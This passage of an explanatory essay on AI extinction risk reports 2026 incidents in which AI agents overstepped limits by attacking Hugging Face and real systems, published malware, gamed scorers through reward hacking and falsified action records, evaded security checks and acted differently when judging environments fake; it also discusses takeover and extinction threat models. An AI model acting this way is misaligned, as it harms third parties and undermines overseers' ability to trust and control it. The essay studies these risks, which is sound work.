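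Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks such fears project human nature onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI has no such history. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because otherwise it can't complete the task. LeCun is right that machines need not have a drive to survive, but Russell's argument requires only a machine that plans ahead and has a goal that shutdown would frustrate. LeCun's stronger objection is that engineers can build in other objectives as guardrails, which could outweigh the machine's reason to resist.

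Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that although power may be useful for almost any goal, it does not follow that most intelligent agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

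Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concerns the value of keeping options open. In a simple version, a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. Each of the ten states has a different score. Across all the possible ways to assign those scores, shutdown gets the highest one in a tenth of cases, and in the rest the machine does better by staying on.

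Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish the catastrophic version of the claim, and the example supports him. Developers do not choose what to reward at random, so an outcome that follows from most possible scorings is not necessarily a likely outcome of training. A machine can also stay on without harming anyone. The case for danger therefore requires, besides the usefulness of power, a reason to think that the machine's other goals would fail to restrain it.

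### Why training may miss the intended goal

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares look for that reason in how developers make modern AI systems. Developers first train a large network of adjustable numbers to predict text. They then set it tasks, score the results and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. No one writes a goal into the system. Because the score depends only on behaviour, two goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training task earn the same score, and developers cannot tell from it which one the system has acquired.

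Thorstad describes a game-playing agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Collecting every key worked well in training, because the agent needed keys to open chests. When the researchers moved it to mazes full of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the behaviour carried over to the new setting but the intended goal did not. Sometimes the score itself is wrong, as when another agent earned points for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

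In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, which left humans with a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Nobody studying early humans could have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue odd things that happened to go with high scores in training, and they think these are very unlikely to include a world of free and happy people. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction.

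The comparison with evolution shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a desire for another. It is less helpful for predicting how far an AI's goals will differ from what its training rewarded. Most people still eat food that nourishes them and love their children, which is roughly what natural selection favoured. Evolution also had no foresight, whereas developers can inspect an AI and retrain it.

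An AI system whose goals differ slightly from human goals need not be dangerous. In Thorstad's example, a system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that puts far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight on another goal that it outweighs everything else. Thorstad thinks the known cases of misgeneralisation fall far short of this, and notes that many involve very simple systems.

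### Learning values from human text

A language model has a better source of information about human values than an agent in a maze, since its training text includes a large part of what people have written about right and wrong. Thorstad tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by asking it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Russell had imagined such a machine giving everyone tumours to speed up the trials. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies, and when Thorstad suggested giving people tumours, it refused, answering that the aim was to save lives.

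This shows that a superintelligence would not naively misunderstand its instructions, but it is weak evidence about motives. A con artist understands honesty very well, and a model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question correctly. A better test is a long task in which decent conduct gets in the way of success. Anthropic reports that in one such test, a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and gave a justification for it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies accidentally ran much larger tests of this kind.

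### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on cybersecurity exercises, each supposedly in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out why. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

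The agents' motive was narrow. Some of the exercises were accidentally unsolvable, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they tried to learn how to fool the scorer. The investigators had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that 66 also had a broader interest in shared computing facilities or login credentials. In fact, OpenAI did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so they could have passed by handing them in.

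This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Passing a test is a modest goal, but when the direct route was closed, hundreds of agents went after information, computers and access that belonged to other people. They did not, however, put their own survival first. A number of agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, and some of them wrote that their own chances were already close to nil. This supports LeCun's point about the missing survival instinct, but its absence did not make the agents safer, because it let the group run experiments that no self-interested agent would have volunteered for.

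The agents had also absorbed much of human morality. In their written reasoning, they often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another, though deeply involved in the hacking, vetoed a plan to email a researcher under what it considered false pretences. These objections rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Loyalty to one's own group is also a human value, and human writing has many examples of people who did wrong because everyone around them was doing it.

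Concealment was common, but the agents mostly aimed it at automated systems. They frequently reasoned about how to evade automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI. At least a fifth of them also showed a clear interest in fooling the scorer by falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed to falsify some records in small trials. METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who investigate an incident depend on the same records.

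The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and they left much of the reading to AI systems, including one that OpenAI had used in the same exercises. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important without a notice saying so. The agreed scope left out the two most important questions for predicting stronger systems, which are how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

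### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems in four incidents, also during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July the company described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, likewise treated such cases as containment failures. But by September Anthropic had concluded that the models' conduct was also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task despite the risk of doing harm.

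In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were probably real at about 1 per cent of its steps. Researchers then re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but carried on at much the same rate. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

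Instructions also lost their effect on the model quickly. When the researchers reminded it which systems were within the exercise, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more steps since then.

The other models behaved differently. An internal research model called off its attack once it concluded that its surroundings were real, although it continued in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that it had permission. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the four incidents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But misconfiguration cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK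 AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

None of these systems tried to disempower anyone, so they are not examples of the catastrophic power-seeking that Thorstad asks to see. The cases show that a model can do harm without a strange final goal, by giving too much weight to an ordinary one. They also weaken his complaint that the evidence comes from toy systems. Anthropic found no single cause, but it mainly suspects reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight regular Claude models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38 per cent of runs, so the cheating it learned in training had extended to breaking into a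 company's computers.

Training can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of them trained with exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without them, which staff found much more usable, and now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while a version trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8. Newer models also did better in a simulation modelled on the incidents, where Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

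### Would there be a second attempt?

Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect progress like this to carry over to AI that is strong enough to take over the world. Developers can test their methods only on weaker AI, and if the methods then fail on the stronger kind, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot repair the probe after launch, and many probes have failed because conditions in space differed from those in the tests.

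The comparison assumes a sharp line between AI that is too weak and AI that is strong enough. If capability rises gradually, some systems in between will be able to do serious but not irreparable damage, and developers can learn from them. OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 were such systems, and Anthropic has since changed its training and monitoring. An AI trying to become superintelligent might also have to contend with other AI systems and wary people. How much this helps depends on the pace of progress. If AI does ten years of research in one, as in Ord's example, ten years' worth of new systems will arrive while developers spend a year studying an accident.

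A more serious problem is that a system's conduct might change once it is strong enough to stop people from switching it off. The pi-calculating machine has a reason to behave well until then, so a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of its goals. No investigator found a plan like that in 2026, but Anthropic did find that a model's conduct can depend on what it takes its surroundings to be. In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the reverse, a system that behaves well in tests and badly outside them. In both cases, test results are a poor guide to behaviour outside the test, and Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

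The evidence is therefore far less conclusive than the book's title suggests. Developers have produced models with badly weighted goals, and they have made later models better. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably fix the specific failures it found, but it describes robustly aligning extremely powerful models as an unsolved technical problem.

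## Could AI cause human extinction?

The third of the five claims is that a superintelligence at odds with humanity could kill or subjugate everyone. People who argue about this often have different outcomes in mind. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some experts who speak of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Evidence that one of these outcomes is likely may not apply to the others.

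### Four outcomes

- A disaster that kills many people. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to help plan an attack that kills ten million people, and governments then catch them and restore order. It would be one of the worst crimes in history, but no AI would have taken control of anything.
- An AI takeover. Suppose AI systems gain command of the world's armies, banks and power stations, and people submit because resistance looks hopeless. Humanity has lost control of the world, but nearly everyone is alive.
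- The death of most people. Suppose a takeover kills 99 people in every 100. About 80 million are left, roughly the population of Germany.
- The death of everyone. Only this is extinction.

AI could cause human extinction without taking over, if people used it to make weapons that kill everyone. A takeover could also come centuries before extinction. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that many researchers worry less about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries.

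The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning far ahead, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. The question of extinction is therefore about future systems, and most of the evidence comes from reasoning about the obstacles they would have to overcome.

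### Why it is hard to kill everyone

About eight billion people live in places as varied as deserts, rainforests, Arctic villages and remote islands. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, to cause human extinction a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand and respond to the threat.

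Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. If 5,000 survivors increased by 1 per cent a year, their descendants would number eight billion after a little over 1,400 years. At a tenth of that rate, which is closer to how populations grew before industry, it would take about 14,000 years, which is still short compared with the age of the species.

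Survivors would not need modern civilisation either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that communities differ in how much they depend on infrastructure, so destroying the world's institutions would not cause extinction unless something else killed the people who were left. Losing electricity and long-distance trade would be deadly in a large city but much less so in a village that grows its own food.

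All this is more reassuring about unintended threats, such as plagues, than about a machine with the goal of killing everyone, because the machine could search for survivors.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

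They examined three classes of threat.

- Nuclear war. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all.
- Engineered disease. Here the team could not say whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them afterwards or kill them in some other way.
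- Deliberate changes to the climate. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. A hostile project on an industrial scale could in principle leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the authors calling this "a true extinction threat", although they found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

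The team concluded that the AI would need four things to succeed in any of the three cases. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade or deceive people into helping it and overlooking what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply and computers had died, because killing the last survivors would take further work.

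RAND found that AI would have great difficulty killing everyone, but its full findings are less comforting. RAND acknowledges that the climate scenario might falsify its hypothesis. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Some of the obstacles may not last. According to ABC News, RAND considered it impossible "at present" for AI to cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards, but said this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. AI would also no longer need human maintainers if robots could do their jobs.

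The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, made two objections in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. One is that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to the three methods that a few humans thought of. This is true, but no finding could answer it, because someone can always suppose another method. A critic who relies on this objection is asserting the existence of a method they have no evidence for.

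The other objection is much stronger. RAND's team studied an AI that has to destroy humanity while people can still notice and fight back, but conquerors seldom kill the whole population. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. If an AI could win control in a similar way, it would no longer have to hide, and it could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Dutch example shows that conquest can require killing only a tiny share of the population, though it does not show that a machine could conquer the world.

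### From an accident to an extinction

In an October 2026 paper, Sienicki and Sienicki present a "failure-mode analysis", an engineering term for tracing the ways a system can break down. They set out the steps by which a dangerous use or malfunction of AI could lead to human extinction. The AI has to do serious harm in the world, the harm has to spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation has to follow, and then survival or recovery has to fail as well. They do not estimate how likely extinction is.

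Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is good evidence that AI agents can do damage their developers did not intend, but not that such damage could spread until civilisation collapsed, or that nobody would survive the collapse.

They also write the total risk as a sum. In simpler symbols than theirs,

P = c × (1 − q) + d

Here P is the probability of a permanent disaster, meaning extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. c is the probability that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes if such a catastrophe happens. d is the probability of reaching one of these outcomes without such a catastrophe, for instance through a slow loss of control.

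Suppose, for illustration, that c is 10 per cent, q is 95 per cent and d is 1 per cent. The catastrophe route then contributes 0.5 per cent to a total risk of 1.5 per cent, so most of the risk comes from the route that involves no catastrophe. The formula is true by definition, so it cannot settle how worried anyone should be. It is useful for catching two common mistakes, treating c as the chance of extinction and forgetting d.

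Sienicki and Sienicki hold that AI could contribute to extinction without any hostility or intention to harm. This seems to contradict RAND, which concluded that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios unless somebody was trying to cause it. They probably differ because RAND's scenarios take place in a world that people still run, where they can stop an industrial process that is poisoning them. If machines were in charge, people might die from a side effect that nobody had the power to stop.

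### Would an AI in control kill everyone?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, examines what would follow an AI takeover. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power rather than acquiring it through an honest bargain with people.

An AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole would have a motive to kill people, because they might attack it or build a competing AI. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post defending the view that it would, makes this point with the question "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The motive weakens as the AI grows more powerful, since a superintelligence with overwhelming power would gain little by killing people who could not hurt it.

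Greenblatt replies that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing would be a gamble for an AI that could build up its power quietly instead. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, several readers pointed out a weakness in the comparison with coups. People who seize a country usually need its inhabitants as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and they fear foreign sanctions. An AI with robots would not need the inhabitants, and after a worldwide takeover no foreign governments would be left. It would still need people until the robots were ready, so the danger from this motive would grow as automation advanced.

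The other main motive is the need for resources. An AI with an endless goal, such as calculating pi in the earlier example, has a reason to keep acquiring energy and materials. If it covered the planet with factories and power stations, it could heat the oceans or destroy the living things that people depend on as a side effect. Greenblatt thinks an AI with full power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them all, most likely in this way.

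An AI could also acquire a distorted goal about people, because they feature so heavily in its training, and kill them or change them beyond recognition. Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

### Reasons to spare people

The case that humans would survive starts with how little an AI would lose by keeping them alive. Greenblatt estimates that moving people into shelters, or otherwise keeping them alive, would delay an AI's industrial growth by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Even an AI that didn't mind waiting would lose some resources to a delay, because the expansion of the universe steadily carries galaxies out of reach. But that happens over billions of years, so the loss would probably be well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would increase the loss, though it would probably still be less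 than a billionth.

If sparing people takes so little, a very slight concern for them might be enough, and AI systems might pick that up from human writing. Greenblatt sees three ways slight concern could still fail. An impatient AI might regard even a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs might be locked in an industrial race in which none could risk slowing down. Or an AI might have the concern and never act on it, much as large organisations often neglect small, easy aims unrelated to their main business.

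A reader raised a deeper objection in the discussion of the *Notes*. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared slightly about people might choose an extra galaxy over a living Earth, because even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount to give up.

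Greenblatt answers that another kind of caring makes one willing to give up a small share of one's resources, however rich one becomes. Most people would not kill a planet of harmless aliens to gain one more galaxy. This is a fair description of people, but it is much less clear that a machine would be like them. Another reader argued that if developers had managed to give an AI genuine concern for human beings, it would probably not have taken over. Greenblatt thinks a little of this concern could arise by default, without much effort at alignment.

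The conduct of AI agents in 2026 is weak evidence on this question. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acquired moral scruples in training, but these rarely changed what they did. The comparison is loose because the agents were considering a break-in rather than a massacre, and respecting their scruples would have meant giving up the whole task rather than a billionth of it.

The remaining reason for sparing people is bargaining. An AI might one day meet aliens who would offer it something in return for having kept humanity alive. Greenblatt also takes seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and keep their side of a bargain on that basis. In the later discussion, he weights trade of any sort against kindness at about 60 to 40. This is the most speculative part of the case, because it requires other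 civilisations to exist, to care about human survival and to offer more than anyone who wants something else. A trading partner might also be just as satisfied with frozen or digital copies of people.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if a takeover occurs, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive, and the chance of extinction is about 25 per cent. The expected death toll is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the actual toll could be lower or higher.

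He begins with industrial growth. He puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive is not enough at 20 per cent. This gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He raises the figure to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care much more than slightly and others might not want rapid growth. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity. He then adds two other causes.

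| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| A goal of killing or altering people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | a quarter of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial growth does not cause extinction. The middle column adds up to 24 per cent, close to Greenblatt's 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds 26 points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

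He counts people as dead if an AI changes them so much against their will that they effectively become someone else, but not if they agree to live on as digital minds. He counts an outcome as extinction only if it results from the takeover and happens within 300 years of it.

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate, which nobody can measure. One reader who found the reasoning sound put the chance of an AI caring even a little, with trade included, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 in the same calculation lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68 per cent to 12. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent.

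### Few deaths or nearly all

A published reply to Greenblatt argues that the average is misleading, because a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone, and would seldom kill something like half. The reply estimates expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 per cent of humanity. Across all futures, including those without a takeover, it gives only an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity.

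Part of the argument is that people would resist. If they saw machines making the planet uninhabitable, they would fight as hard as they could. They might win, in which case most would survive, or they might lose to an AI that now had a strong reason to exterminate them. Only a very particular level of concern for people would lead an AI to let billions die as a side effect but protect the rest. It would have to care enough to avoid exterminating them, but too little to prevent the side effect.

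The reply also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are full, and an army protects civilians until the enemy defeats it. Similarly, most air accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only half the passengers.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because passengers die together in one fuselage, whereas humanity's main protection is that people are spread over a whole planet. The argument about resistance also assumes that people would see the danger before the machines had secured control. If an AI disarmed them first, they might never put up a desperate fight, and deaths from industrial growth could stop at any level. Dispersal might not protect people for long, however, if an AI's power grew quickly. Before 1945 people could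 not destroy a city centre in an instant, but within a few decades they had enough weapons to do it tens of thousands of times. An AI might likewise pass quickly from being able to kill most people to being able to kill everyone.

The two positions also differ widely on extinction. The reply gives a 29 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant alive in captivity, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people. These figures again include futures without a takeover. The reply's figure of 89 per cent for deaths after a takeover makes sense only if nearly all the futures with few deaths are ones without a takeover. In that case, roughly three in four takeovers would leave everyone, or almost everyone, dead. Greenblatt puts extinction at one in four and expects most people to survive in many takeover scenarios.

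### Is extinction the default?

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than either. They expect everyone to die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, which implies that survival after a takeover would be very unlikely. Their prediction is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25 per cent, because it also covers whether a takeover happens, while his figure assumes that one already has.

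Greenblatt agrees with them about an AI that has complete power and no motive to keep people alive, but he finds it implausible that such an AI is overwhelmingly the likely result. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, another critic puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50 per cent than 99, and guesses that killing people would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

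Their disagreement therefore depends on whether an advanced AI would have a single goal or, like a person, many. A machine that valued only the number of digits of pi would never accept a loss of even a billionth to keep people alive, since they would add nothing to its total. Extinction is the default outcome if such a machine has the power to cause it. A system with a mixture of aims, some of them copied from human beings, might well accept that loss. The models of 2026 seem closer to the second kind, but nobody knows whether the mixture would survive in a far more capable system that had begun to revise its own aims.

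This evidence makes extinction after a takeover a serious possibility, but no one has shown that it is the "default" outcome. Greenblatt does not think the exact probability matters much for what people should do now. Whether it is 10 or 90 per cent, any survivors of a takeover would have lost control of their future.

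## What it would mean for people to become obsolete

The fourth of the five claims is that even obedient AI could make people unnecessary. This would only require employers, armies and governments to find, task by task, that a machine does the job better or more cheaply.

### Horses and chess players

Being obsolete means no longer being needed, which is different from being unemployed. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, yet the economy could not have run without workers. Conversely, if machines could do all the work, a government could still give everybody a job even though nobody's work was needed.

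Being outperformed does not make people obsolete. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still play chess. Some make a living at it because spectators want to watch people compete against each other.

The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, but tractors and lorries pulled more cheaply, so farmers stopped breeding them.

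Obsolescence also doesn't make anyone worthless. A newborn baby does no useful work, but her parents would not exchange her for something that did. Whether it would be bad for machines to replace people depends on what matters, not on who is useful.

When customers want only the result, machines can replace people as engines replaced horses. People can still find work where customers want a human being, as chess players do even though computers play better. The comparison with horses may be too gloomy, because people can own property and hire one another.

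### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will take all the work is comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as the better one has limited time.

Suppose that in an hour a computer can produce 100 designs or answer 20 letters, and a person can produce 1 design or answer 2 letters. The computer is a hundred times better at designing and ten times better at answering letters. If the person spends an hour on letters, that frees six minutes of computer time, enough for 10 more designs. The person could have produced only 1 design in that hour, so employing them to answer letters is worthwhile.

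The same numbers limit the person's pay, because no employer will pay more for an hour of human work than the price of the six minutes of computer time it saves. If computer time costs $100 an hour, the limit is $10 an hour. It drops to $1 if computer time falls to $10 an hour, even though the person works just as well as before and still has a comparative advantage in letters.

Whether anyone can live on $1 an hour depends on what else has become cheaper. The wage still buys 10 designs, because designs now cost a tenth as much. But if a loaf of bread still costs $2, an hour's work now buys half a loaf instead of five. Horses also had a comparative advantage, since a horse could always have pulled a cart and freed a lorry for something more important, but eventually that work was worth less than the hay the horse ate.

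### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who has served on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out what this ceiling would do to a whole economy. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any job a person can, including physical jobs, since computers can control machinery. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

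He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is whatever the economy must have more of in order to keep growing, which might include producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this type, output settles into a simple form:

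Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the computing power of the economy's machines, and H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything that workers do. If each unit of computing produces A, workers together earn A × H out of a total output of A × (Q + H), so their share of income is H / (Q + H). That share is a half when Q equals H and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H, and it keeps falling towards zero as Q grows. People in supplementary jobs earn even less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise a machine would have the job.

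Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. He also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second, which would make the human contribution too small to notice. The comparison with brains is rough. If a machine needs much less computing than a brain to do the same job, human work is equivalent to less computing, and labour's share of income falls sooner.

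"Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", Restrepo writes, but in his model nobody would miss us. He still denies that AGI would make human skills obsolete, because they would earn a wage. By "obsolete" he means worthless, but his model does describe people becoming obsolete in the sense of no longer being needed.

Restrepo's most hopeful result is that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the wider economy would have to pay them at least that much. The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and rents combined would still rise.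 But workers who own no land could still be worse off, since rents could rise while wages fall.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less hopeful about wages. They break work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises every year. Much depends on whether there is a hardest task. If human abilities are limited, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines will eventually be able to do every task that humans can.

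| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | grow with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | complete in 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | complete in 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | very fast at first, then slow | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

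In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before machines can do everything. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks until there are more workers than those tasks need, and from then on an extra worker adds no more value than an extra machine. Investment pushes wages up, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable as the economy accumulates machines. This is why wages recover in the last scenario. Output grows strongly throughout, and its growth rate reaches 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario.

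With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the collapse leaves wages nearly two-thirds below their initial level, which is what workers in their model would earn if there were no machines at all. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work, so wages could fall far below today's level without violating his guarantee.

Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model. Wages then eventually collapse even under business as usual. They peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Letting machines do research instead raises everyone's income, including wages. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but do not model them together, so the long-run outcome for wages is open.

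### What might keep people needed

The first hope is that customers will still want people to do some jobs. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for humans, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether parents would turn down a far better diagnosis for their sick child because a machine made it.

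He is probably right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but he is wrong about chess, because no amount of computing power can turn a machine into a human opponent. When customers specifically want a human, the ceiling on pay disappears, and pay can rise with the customers' income. Nobody knows how large this demand would be, and it could shrink. Korinek and Suh suggest that using human judges might become hard to justify if machines were demonstrably fairer, and that people might one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

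A government could also hold back automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages then grow steadily instead of collapsing, but society eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

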